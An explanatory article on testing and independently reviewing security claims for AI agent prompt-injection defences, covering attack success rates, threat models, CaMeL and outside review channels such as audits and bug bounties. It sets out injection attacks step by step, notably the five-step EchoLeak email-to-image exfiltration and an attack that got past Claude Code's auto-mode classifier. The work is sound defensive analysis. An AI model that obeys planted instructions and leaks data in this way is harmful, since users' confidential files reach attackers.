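# Independent review and red-teaming of AI agent security claims before publication

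## Why is the maker's own security test not enough?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions in several steps, using tools such as an email account, a web browser, a command line or a database. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools (*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, 2026).

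People who build protective software for AI agents make security claims about it, which state how well a system resists specified attacks. Many ask outsiders to attack or criticise the work before they publish. Suppose a developer has written a filter to block any instructions that an attacker has planted in what an agent's tools return. She tested it on 1,000 attacks from a public benchmark, ten got through, and she wants to announce that it "blocks 99% of prompt injections". Although she is honest and her arithmetic is right, the claim may be badly wrong, and she is poorly placed to find that out alone.

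### From a poisoned email to a leaked file

Prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the person typing to the model, and indirect when the text arrives through a web page, an email or a tool result, which makes the user the victim. The text can be invisible to a person. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of white letters on a white background, and adds that even a plain text file can carry an injection. Agents are vulnerable because, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains, the developer's trusted instructions and outside data generally reach the model as one combined input, with no clear separation between them.

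EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant inside Microsoft's office software), shows the whole route. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace it in five steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business. It contains instructions for Copilot, worded as though for a human reader.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot about some internal matter. Copilot searches for relevant material and pulls in the attacker's email alongside confidential documents.
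3. Copilot follows the planted instructions and writes an answer containing an image whose web address has confidential data packed into it.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically.
5. That request carries the data to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't click on anything, and the attacker never had an account at the company. Microsoft had a filter to catch emails of this kind, but the email got past it. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft repaired its servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Telling the affected party about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before making it public is called coordinated disclosure. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

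The developer Willison describes a similar attack from January 2026 in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*. A user asked the email assistant Superhuman AI to summarize recent mail, and one planted message caused the assistant to send the contents of dozens of other emails to a form the attacker controlled.

### Why resistance belongs to the whole system

Several kinds of tool aim to stop this. Some rework the prompt so that the model can tell outside text from instructions. Filters scan for planted instructions before the model acts on them, sometimes as early as when an email is processed. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes one such filter in Microsoft's email protection, added because Copilot can reach hidden text in a message once the search index has picked it up. Sandboxes restrict the files and network connections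 an agent can touch. Permission rules limit what it may read, other rules block routes through which data could leave, and some products require the user to approve each risky action. Scanners and test suites look for weaknesses but don't block attacks.

Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. The hypothetical filter is probabilistic. Deterministic defences are stronger, but only against the attacks their designers foresaw. EchoLeak, for example, also got past two fixed safeguards on outgoing links and images.

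When the software company Red Hat introduced a test framework called MiDojo in August 2026, it described resistance to injection as "a system-level property". This resistance depends on the model, the software around it, the tools, the data they can reach, and how all of these interact. A model can pass a scan and still fail once a developer connects it to a tool that reads poisoned data. EchoLeak depended on more than the model, since the leak required access to confidential files, a search that mixed those files with a stranger's email, and a program that loaded images automatically.

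A security test has to run on the complete system. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from a community project on software security, recommends sending attacks along the same route as untrusted data, with the filters, tools and permissions used in production. It also recommends repeating the runs, because a model's output varies. MiDojo puts fake tools between the agent and the real ones and plants attacks in what the tools return. It separately scores whether the agent resisted the attacks and whether it still finished the user's task. A run does not count as a pass if the agent never read the planted text.

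Suppose our developer fed her 1,000 attacks straight into the filter, with no agent attached. She would learn how the filter sorts those texts, but not how many of the ten that slipped through would have led an agent to do harm, or how much legitimate mail the filter blocks. A filter that blocks everything would score 100% on her test. The field usually reports the attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. That figure is unclear unless the tester states what was counted, such as texts that passed a filter or agents that were hijacked.

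Her number also depends on a threat model she has not written down: who the attacker is, what they know, what they can access, how often they can try and what they want. Each of these can change the result a lot. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times instead of once across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### How makers misjudge their own work

The benchmark in the example is a static test, a fixed list of attacks written without regard to the defence under test. Real attackers can do better with an adaptive attack, which they design or revise based on how the defence works and responds. CAISI compared the two on an agent running a Claude model from October 2024. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of the tasks in a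 simulated office and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, so neither percentage describes a current agent, but the comparison still shows that an accurate result on a static test can be a very poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a preliminary paper, describes a similar gap for published defences, some of which went from near-zero reported attack success to over 90%. It also criticises the lack of adaptive testing.

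The filter's maker should also write adaptive attacks herself, and they will help, but they will be based on the same understanding of the problem as the filter. If she thought of an attack, such as splitting an instruction across two emails, the filter probably already handles it, while any attack she didn't think of will be missing from both the filter and the test.

The maker also decides when to stop testing. Suppose 80 of 1,000 attacks get through her filter on the first run. She reads those 80, adds rules to catch them, and runs the same list again, and this time ten get through. The second figure partly measures how well the filter handles attacks she has just patched it against, and a fresh set of 1,000 might bring the rate back towards 8%. She stops at ten because blocking 99% looks like success, and most people look for mistakes in a test only when they dislike the result.

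The maker needs a good result for the paper, the customers or the job, and this can skew her test without any bad faith. In 1998 the cryptographer Schneier wrote in *Crypto-Gram* that parts of the documentation for a much-publicised encryption product seemed written to deceive, but he concluded that "ignorance is probably a better explanation". The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison quotes, sees the same problem in companies that trust AI output because nothing has gone wrong yet. He says they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

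### Two principles from cryptography

Cryptographers faced these problems long before language models existed. In "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer", from the same 1998 newsletter, Schneier writes that anyone, from the clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can easily "create an algorithm that he himself can't break". He says it is hard to create one that others cannot break after years of analysis, and that the only way to show an algorithm is that strong is to let the best analysts try to break it for years. His own team spent over 1,000 hours attacking Twofish, a cipher they had designed, and he credits whatever confidence they had to every member's experience breaking other people's ciphers.

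The remark has since become known as "Schneier's Law". *Schneier's Law* traces the name to the writer Cory Doctorow in 2004 and notes that Charles Babbage had observed the same conviction among codemakers in 1864. A single outside review is not enough either. *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, and when the client sent back a repaired version, the firm broke that in two days. If the firm had found nothing in the first afternoon and stopped, the original cipher would have passed outside review even though it could be broken in a day.

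The other, older principle comes from Kerckhoffs, whose article *La cryptographie militaire* of January 1883 set out six requirements for an army's cipher system. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. He was referring to the material part of the system (the tables, codebooks and machines), not the key, which correspondents keep to themselves and can change. He reasoned that too many people in an army must carry these materials, and that the army might lose some to the enemy in any engagement.

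If a filter's 99% result depends on attackers not knowing its private rules, the filter violates Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even when attackers know its design. Attackers can learn about the rules by installing the filter themselves, or by sending it messages and watching which ones get through. Under the principle, the maker need not publish everything, but she should design and test the filter as though attackers had already read its design.

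Neither principle transfers perfectly to filters. Users of a cipher can lose the machine, change the key and carry on. A filter usually has no equivalent of a key, so whatever an attacker learns about it stays useful until the maker rebuilds it. Nobody expects a filter to be unbreakable either, and its developer claims only a rate. Schneier's point therefore applies in a weaker form: her rate holds for attacks she could obtain or think up.

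### Kinds of outside review

Outsiders can examine such a claim in several ways, and people often use the names loosely.

- Informal peer review is unpaid reading or trying-out by knowledgeable people, with no editor, fixed procedure or duty to reach a verdict.
- In red-teaming, a red team (people or programs the maker asks to attack the system) looks for its weaknesses.
- A paid audit is an examination under contract, in which a firm checks an agreed scope for a fee and delivers a report.
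- Academic peer review puts a manuscript before referees chosen by a journal or conference, who judge the argument and evidence and often never run the code.
- Artefact evaluation concerns the artefact, meaning the code, data, prompts and logs that let others rerun a test, and evaluators check whether it works and yields the results in the paper.
- A public challenge invites anyone to attack under published rules, often for a prize.

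Referees, red-teamers and challenges each contribute something different. A referee would probably ask the developer what her 1,000 attacks were, but not try any of them. A red-teamer might get past the filter in an afternoon without reading the sentence about 99%. Challenges attract more participants and attacks than a small team could assemble. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Ahmad, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2026) reports on one in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3%. That competition now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a companion contest with large prizes that comes closer to testing the whole system because it targets agent software as deployed.

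A review of any type is independent if the maker does not control the reviewer's scope, methods or conclusions. A paid audit may meet that standard even when a friend's review, done as a favour, does not.

### Why the review should come before publication

Developers usually publish a technical report, which gives the full account of methods, results and limits, and a summary (a post, abstract or press release), which is all that most readers see. While both are drafts, a reviewer's objection is easy to address. The developer can change "blocks 99% of prompt injections" to "blocked 990 of 1,000 attacks from one public list" in a minute. If the reviewer has found a working attack, the developer can repair the filter and decide on any redaction (removing material from the report before publication) while no one is yet exposed.

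Once a security claim is published, other people act on it. Someone who trusts a filter because of the claim may install it and give an agent access to a mailbox they would otherwise have kept closed. Schneier made this point about a remote-access program whose encryption an eavesdropper could break by hand. He argued that its claim to be secure made it more dangerous than a program with no security.

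A case from August 2026 shows how soon a reported attack can follow a release, even when a large company has commissioned outside testing. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. As Willison recounts, Anthropic hired a firm, Trajectory Labs, to test it on 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. On 8 August Willison asked for more independent confirmation, and on 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans. On 27 August he reported an attack by Rehberger that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time. A reader then pointed out, and Willison agreed, that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed planted instructions. Instead, the attacker had arranged the files so that innocent-looking code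 ran something harmful. The result of 0 out of 720 may well still be valid for the attacks it covered, but users who relied on the default during those thirteen days needed protection from both kinds of attack.

Repairs after release can also be slow or come too late. Willison describes how the makers of Cline, another coding agent, did not promptly address a private report of an injection flaw, and an anonymous attacker then published an unauthorised version of their software. Microsoft took until May to fix a flaw it had learned of in January, even though it could do so on its own servers without any action by customers. A small team whose filter runs on other people's machines has to persuade each user to update.

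## What must a security claim say before anyone can check it?

No test could disprove a developer's claim that her filter "blocks 99% of prompt injections", as worded, because she hasn't stated which injections she means. If a reviewer got one attack past the filter, she could fairly reply that it belonged to the other 1%, and if he got fifty past, that those attacks were unusual.

Her filter either passes a whole tool result on to the model or blocks it. To repeat her test or compare it with a harder one, a reviewer would need to know the system and its version, the threat model, the set of attacks, the unit she counted, the number of tries, the criterion for success, the number of false alarms, and how much useful work was lost.

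### What the 99% leaves out

The claim must also describe the system around the filter, because resistance depends on the whole system. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

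Added safeguards change the attack success rate just as much. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the company's report on its tests of the model) includes browser tests in which the model reasoned before it acted. Attacks succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products and in 3.9% with them. For the later Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A developer who connects the model to her own browser tool without those safeguards can't count on the same result.

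The filter's maker should also state the threat model her test assumes: an attacker who can put one text in front of the agent, knows nothing about the filter and doesn't try again after failing. Her list of attacks needs a name and a date, because attack lists become outdated. Anthropic reports scores on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, but plays them down because its attacks and scenarios date from earlier models and are relatively simple for current ones. The maker should also disclose whether she changed any of the filter's rules after reading the listed attacks.

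A security claim must also specify what was counted. Anthropic's browser tests included ten attack attempts per scenario. Against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 62.8% of scenarios. Both figures describe the same runs, so a seller could quote whichever looked better. Anthropic also left out injections that the model never viewed. Counting those as failed attacks could only have lowered its rates. The filter's maker counted texts, not hijacked agents, and should say so in her claim.

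Someone has to define a successful attack before the test starts. Suppose a planted instruction asks the agent to forward a contract to an outside address, and the agent drafts the email but never sends it. A red-teamer will want to count the draft as a success, but the filter's maker will not. In its browser tests, Anthropic used a program inside the test environment to determine whether the injection had worked.

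False alarms and lost work are the easiest results for sellers to leave out, because reporting them only makes a product look worse. Anthropic concedes that Opus 4.8 with safeguards resists coding attacks slightly less well than its predecessor, and defends this as a better trade-off between robustness and false positives. Readers can't judge whether it is better, because the system card's discussion of prompt injection gives no false-positive rate. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made the same complaint about a different Anthropic security claim, which also lacked a comparison with existing automated tools.

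### A version someone could test

Suppose the developer goes back and runs the filter on harmless mail, and then runs an agent on ordinary office tasks with the filter on and off. She could now write:

> Version 0.3 of the filter, at its default settings, blocked 990 of the 1,000 attack texts in the March 2026 release of one public benchmark. I sent each text to the filter once, as a tool result, with no agent attached, and counted it as blocked if none of it got through. The people who wrote the attacks did not know the filter. It raised 40 false alarms on 2,000 harmless office emails. An agent finished 180 of 200 ordinary tasks with the filter on and 190 with it off. I have not tested the filter against attackers who know its rules or can try repeatedly.

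In a real announcement she would name the benchmark, the agent and its model. This claim is far less impressive than "blocks 99%" but far more useful, because a reviewer can dispute it. He can run the same list and see whether he also gets 990. He can read the 40 blocked emails and might find that they are all invoices, which would matter much more to an accountant than to a programmer. Or he can accept every number and examine what she admits she hasn't tested.

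### What a 1% failure rate amounts to

Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for an earlier model, Opus 4.5, working in a browser, and wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk". The filter's maker has the same 1% rate but reports it as 99% of attacks blocked.

Ten failures in 1,000 attacks is a 1% failure rate, but another 1,000 attacks of the same sort probably wouldn't produce exactly ten again. The 95% interval, which allows for this chance variation, runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the true rate were 0.5%, ten or more attacks would succeed in only about 3% of such tests. If it were 1.8%, ten or fewer would succeed about as rarely. A true rate well outside that range would therefore make this result surprising.

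The interval accounts only for chance, and it is valid only if the 1,000 texts are separate attacks drawn at random from the kind she cares about. If the benchmark consists of 20 templates, each reworded 50 times, she may have closer to 20 attacks than 1,000, and the correct interval would be much wider. If all ten failures came from one template, the filter might also be missing a whole technique.

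Small tests can mislead even when the tester reports them carefully. In one set of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 operated a computer's graphical interface, and attackers had 200 attempts at each of 14 test cases. The share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded was 50.0% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The whole increase came from one case, in which a single attempt out of 200 succeeded, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards did harm.

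**Repeated tries.** An attacker who fails can usually send another email. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance reaches 50% after 69 tries. Across the interval for *p*, the chance of a break within 100 tries ranges from about 39% to 84%, so the developer's test gives only a rough estimate of this risk.

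Real attempts are not independent, though. Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with strong attacks, and according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, 4.7% succeeded on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, about 38% would have succeeded within ten and 99% within 100. The likely reason for the difference is that some situations are easy to exploit, while others resist however often the attacker tries. Early attempts succeed in the easy situations, so later attempts mostly face the hard ones.

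The filter may run on fixed rules, in which case the same ten of the 1,000 texts get through every time and the rest never do. An attacker who sends one text from the list 100 times then gains nothing over sending it once. An attacker who sends 100 different texts from the list has about a 65% chance of hitting one of the ten, and an attacker who knows which ten they are needs only one email. All three face a filter with the same measured failure rate of 1%, so the number of tries means little without the threat model. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula suggests.

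The developer's filter raised 40 false alarms in 2,000 emails, a rate of 2%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. If one item in 10,000 is malicious, the filter will wrongly block about 200 of the 9,999 harmless items and almost certainly catch the one attack, so there will be about 200 false alarms for each true one.

An agent that reads 500 items a day would raise ten false alarms daily and meet a real attack every twenty days. A person who has to check every alarm will probably soon start clicking "allow" without reading. If nobody checks, the agent loses ten harmless items a day, and some of them will matter to the task. For even half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, and 2,000 harmless emails are far too few to measure a rate that low. The attack rate of one in 10,000 items is an assumption, and for a user who is attacked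 more often, a larger share of the same filter's alarms would be true. So the developer should publish the false-alarm rate and let users apply their own estimate of how often they are attacked.

### Rates, guarantees and comparisons

The rewritten claim states a measured rate, so one more successful attack doesn't refute it, because a rate of 1% already allows for some failures. To challenge the claim, a reviewer has to run enough attacks of the stated kind to show that the rate is higher, or show that that kind of attack is too narrow to be of interest.

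A guarantee by design is a claim that the system cannot take some action, whatever input the model receives. The defence is deterministic, and a single working attack refutes the claim. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is a good example of how to justify such a claim.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the quarterly report to the address in Anna's last email. In CaMeL, a privileged model that sees only the user's request writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the report. A second, quarantined model without tools reads the email and returns the address. Willison had proposed this split between two models in 2023. Text planted in the email can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads the email. But the planted text can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the report there.

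*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later paper that builds on CaMeL, explains how CaMeL closes that gap with labels. Each value has a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Ordinary software runs the program step by step. Before each tool call, it checks the call, its input values and their labels against a policy, which returns "allow" or "deny". If the attacker's address is not among the report's permitted readers, the email isn't sent, even if the planted text has fooled the quarantined model.

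To check a guarantee like this, a reviewer needs an exact statement of the forbidden action, the assumptions behind the guarantee, and the code and policies that enforce it. The guarantee depends on those assumptions, including that someone has written adequate policies. A policy that lets reports go to any address would not stop the agent from sending one to an attacker. The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, not the truth of what it writes. If the user asks only for a summary of Anna's email, planted text could still make the summary false without causing a tool call that the policy could deny.

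CaMeL's measured rates are separate claims from its guarantee. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. The attacks that still succeed don't by themselves refute the guarantee, because the benchmark may include attacks that the guarantee never covered, but a reviewer should ask about each one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on the same benchmark CaMeL is much more secure than three simpler defences: limiting the agent's tools to those the task needs, marking outside text as untrusted, and repeating the user's request after that text. It describes the loss of useful work as comparatively modest.

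The filter's maker can't offer this kind of guarantee, because her filter guesses whether a text is malicious. But a small team can offer a narrow one. For example, an agent in a sandbox with no network connection can't upload a file to an outside server, and a reviewer can test that by checking for any connection, without devising any prompt injections.

A comparison with rival products must give everything that a measured rate needs for each product, under the same conditions. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a fairly good comparison, which states the number of attempts and uses the same number for every model. On a single benchmark, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with probability 2.0%, against 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT 5.6 Sol.

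News reports can easily omit the number of attempts. Gray Swan now runs a public tracker of model safety, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time "within 15 attacks". Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same percentages but leaves out the 15. Opus 5's figure was 2.0% within 15 attempts and 0.2% on one attempt. A reader who doesn't know that Argon's 2.3% covers 15 attempts might compare it with the 0.2% and wrongly conclude that Opus 5 is ten times safer.

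Giving each system the same number of tries does not make a comparison fair if the attacks favour one side. For their browser tests, Anthropic's red-teamers developed attacks against Opus 4.7 and then ran the same attacks on other models. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 78.3% of scenarios against Opus 4.7 and 62.8% against Opus 4.8. Part of that gap may exist because the attacks were developed against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic warns that they may miss weaknesses specific to the other models. The filter's maker could make the same mistake without noticing. If she collected attacks that beat a rival's filter and ran them on both products, her own filter would almost certainly do better.

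### Anthropic's 0% and ClawSecure's 15%

Anthropic published an attack success rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 in agentic coding, where the model writes and runs code using tools. ClawSecure, a security vendor, put the figure at about 15%. The two figures conflict only if both companies tested the same surface (coding, as opposed to browsing or email) with comparable attackers, the same number of tries and the same safeguards. ClawSecure has a commercial reason to want the model to look vulnerable, since customers buy more protection when they feel exposed, and Anthropic has an equally good reason to want it to look secure. These motives don't show which figure is right, and a vendor's press release doesn't prove the figure in it.

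Later tests by Anthropic show how much depends on this. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic again used Shade, an automated adaptive attacker from Gray Swan. As supplied, Shade couldn't find a successful attack on the company's latest models in coding, which would account for a zero. Anthropic and Gray Swan then trained a stronger version against older models, including Opus 4.6, and ran it on 40 coding scenarios. Opus 4.7 no longer scored zero:

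| Opus 4.7 in coding | Success at one try | Scenarios broken within 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking, no safeguards | 2.34% | 60.0% |
| With thinking and safeguards | 0.43% | 25.0% |
| Without thinking or safeguards | 10.43% | 92.5% |
| Without thinking, with safeguards | 1.76% | 52.5% |

"Thinking" here means that the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic warns readers not to compare these results with earlier cards, because the attacker is new. The warning is fair, and it implies that the earlier 0% depended partly on the attacker used.

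Every row starts below 15% at one try and ends above it at 200, so at some number of tries in between, Anthropic's test would have given roughly ClawSecure's 15%. This doesn't confirm ClawSecure's figure, which could come from another surface or count something else, but it does mean that a 15% rate and a 0% rate for the same model can both be accurate.

The vendor's percentage and Anthropic's retest are both evidence that the zero didn't amount to safety, but the retest is much better evidence. Anthropic gave the number of scenarios, the tries and the settings, and it reported results that were unfavourable to it. With thinking and no safeguards, a single try succeeded 7.03% of the time against Opus 4.8, the model it was launching, compared with 2.34% against Opus 4.7. The retest may overstate the risk, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and might do less well on unfamiliar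 ones.

In its launch announcement for Opus 4.7, Anthropic says the model resists prompt injection better than Opus 4.6, but it gives no figure or test conditions and refers readers to the system card for the full discussion. A customer who read only the announcement would have had little information for checking the claim.

Anthropic could settle the dispute by running ClawSecure's attacks on Opus 4.7 in coding, once each, with the settings that produced its zero. If about 15% succeeded, the zero would still be accurate for the attacks Anthropic had used, but nobody could still cite it as the model's resistance to injection in coding. If almost none succeeded, ClawSecure would have to explain what it had counted to get 15%.

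## How do practitioners find outside reviewers?

Now that the developer's claim is specific enough to test, she has to find someone willing to test it, usually without pay. People in her position often complain that good criticism is hard to get. One independent writer on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend) used to post simple versions of proposals on a forum, hoping that readers would point out the flaws, but few did. The writer then used a forum profile to offer $1,000 to anyone who could change the writer's mind. Nobody accepted, though another user admitted to rarely looking at profiles.

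The writer blamed status. Making a proposal that works earns a reputation, but finding flaws in other people's proposals annoys them and shows no special talent, since most proposals fail anyway. This explanation fits security less well, because security people admire skilled attackers and rank them on leaderboards. Still, attackers who want that admiration have better targets than an unknown developer's filter.

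### Where to ask

| Channel | Who answers | Cost to the maker | Usual depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft sent to chosen experts | People she or a colleague knows | A favour owed and a few weeks' wait | An hour or more of reading, sometimes a few attacks |
| Forum post (Hacker News, Reddit, LessWrong) | Whoever sees it that day | An afternoon of replying | Minutes, mostly on the wording |
| Free testing in return for a case study | New firms that need customers | Access to the system, and some publicity | Days or weeks, largely automated |
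| Paid firm | Professional testers | A fee, unless a sponsor pays it | Days or weeks within an agreed scope |
| Workshop or conference | Referees and people in the audience | Months, and often a fee and travel | Close reading, few attacks |
| Marketplace or community catalogue | The catalogue's staff and scanners | Paperwork | A check for malicious or careless code |
| Bounty | Strangers, most of them using AI tools | Prizes, and the time to sort reports | Anything from a guess to a working attack |

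These are rough descriptions, and one keen reader on a forum can outdo a paid firm.

Developers usually get the best criticism for their money by sending a draft to experts, because they can pick people who know the problem and tell them about specific concerns. This tends to fail when the reviewer is an acquaintance who doesn't want to be unkind, and so praises the draft and suggests only minor changes, such as a clearer diagram. Developers will learn more by asking reviewers which attack they would try first than by asking what they think.

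Forum posts reach people a practitioner would never have thought of asking, but many of them will read only the headline. Mixing a request for criticism with promotion doesn't help. Steven, who built an attack scanner called RedForge, launched it on Product Hunt, a site where makers present new products. In the launch post, he asked readers to try a free scan and "tell us what broke", and on the next line asked them to upvote if they cared about AI security. Upvoting is much quicker than running a scan, so a post like this will probably collect more upvotes than reports of flaws.

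Some young firms offer free security testing in return for a case study. *Free AI Security Testing* (aiagentlover, 2025), a Hacker News post, offered to test the AI systems of five to ten companies before the firm sought investment. Within two or three weeks, each company would get a report with steps to reproduce every flaw, suggested fixes and a second test after the repairs. In exchange, the firm wanted access to the system and permission to publish anonymised results. The only commenter objected that this was a lot to ask from an account 19 minutes old, and suggested showing at least a code repository. The objection was fair, because a company accepting the offer would be letting a stranger attack its system. A firm in this position may also care more about finding a dramatic flaw than about measuring an accurate attack success rate, and if it finds no flaws, the reason may be that its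 tool is weak.

The developer could instead give companies her filter for free in return for reports on how it performs. She would hear a lot about harmless emails that it blocked, because users notice those, but very little about attacks that got through, because competent attackers hide them.

Paid firms usually do deeper reviews, but many small teams can't afford them. Sometimes a third party pays, as Mozilla did for curl, a free program and software library for transferring data that has billions of installations. In 2016 curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, suspected that his team was missing something and applied to a Mozilla programme that supported open-source security. Mozilla hired the firm Cure53 to do the audit (Stenberg, *curl security audit*, 2016). The project has now had five external audits, and Stenberg says they help to "prove quality for outsiders to some extent" (*A curl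 audit by Aisle*, 2026).

An audit can miss a weakness because the agreed scope excludes it. Pricing can also distort the result. Y Combinator's *CodeAnt AI* describes a firm that charges nothing unless it finds issues of high or critical severity, which gives it an incentive to overstate their severity.

Workshops and conferences give a developer a deadline and referees with no stake in her filter. But the referees can take months to decide, and users may have installed the software by then. Referees often never run the code, so the developer might learn more by bringing a laptop running the filter to her talk, if people who attack agents attend.

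A marketplace or catalogue of agent tools may review each submission before listing it. Tenable's *Introducing the CyberAgents Exchange AI Inspector* describes the process that the security firm announced in 2026 for its own catalogue. Every submission gets a basic check, and selected high-risk ones get a deeper review by scanners, AI models and people. Reviewers install the tool in an isolated environment, following only its documented steps, and compare its behaviour with its documentation. The approval applies to one saved version of the code, and any material change requires a new review. Tenable also warns its reviewers not to treat an AI model's refusal to analyse a submission as evidence that the submission is safe.

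This process could catch a filter that leaks passwords or doesn't work at all. Checking a 1% failure rate would take a large set of attacks, and Tenable doesn't mention one in its description. Readers may still take a listing as support for that rate, so the developer should say what the catalogue's review covered.

### An arXiv endorsement is not a review

Many AI researchers post papers on arXiv, a public repository whose moderators screen submissions but don't referee them. Someone submitting to a subject category for the first time may need an endorsement from an established author in that field. The endorser enters a six-character code on a web form to say whether the person may submit.

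arXiv's own rules state that endorsement is not peer review. An endorser should know the person or see the paper, and should check that it suits the category, but needn't read it in detail or verify that it is correct. People who ask for endorsements on forums often stress how little work it takes, and one request for a paper on agent security put it at 30 seconds. Some endorsers do more, such as asking for the full draft and running it through an automated review, but that is their own choice.

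If a professor endorses the developer, she may submit her report, but she may not tell readers that a professor has reviewed the filter. If she also wants a review from the professor, she has to ask separately and expect it to take hours.

### How reports overwhelmed curl

A bounty pays strangers for flaws they report. It can attract skilled people who would ignore an emailed request for a review, but also people who submit guesses in the hope of being paid. The best-known bounty program to fail is curl's.

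Seven people handled curl's security reports, and only Stenberg worked on the project full time. In 2025 he estimated that each report took three or four of them between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of his colleagues, he wrote, might have only three hours a week for curl. Language models were making it very easy to send in nonsense. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one such report, in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up.

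In a talk covered by LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, he listed the remedies he had tried. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project closed the bounty at the end of January 2026, blaming "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

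From March the invented reports almost disappeared, but the total number of reports kept rising, to about double the 2025 rate. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), roughly 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI tools became common. A larger share of the other reports than before described real bugs. Ending the payments may have helped, but contributors to more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, so better AI tools probably explain much of it.

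The accurate reports were in some ways a bigger burden, because the team couldn't dismiss them quickly. It received 18 of them on one day in May, as many as had arrived over two months in 2024, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. At his 2025 estimate, 18 reports would take the team between 27 and 216 hours.

The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, says the maintainers felt relief within days and no emergency arose, although he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had gained from the pause. In October the project began sending reports of low and medium severity to its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, but he saw no other way to cope.

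Even invited reviewers can send too many reports. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had joined voluntarily, emailed the maintainers 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, considers the reports high in quality but thinks the service labels bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He says the project may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

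Anyone who offers to review other people's work with an AI tool can easily send them more findings than they can handle. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that a good report begins with a brief paragraph in which a human explains the problem, and the full report follows. A considerate reviewer will also reproduce each finding, merge duplicates, and ask how many the owner can handle before sending 45.

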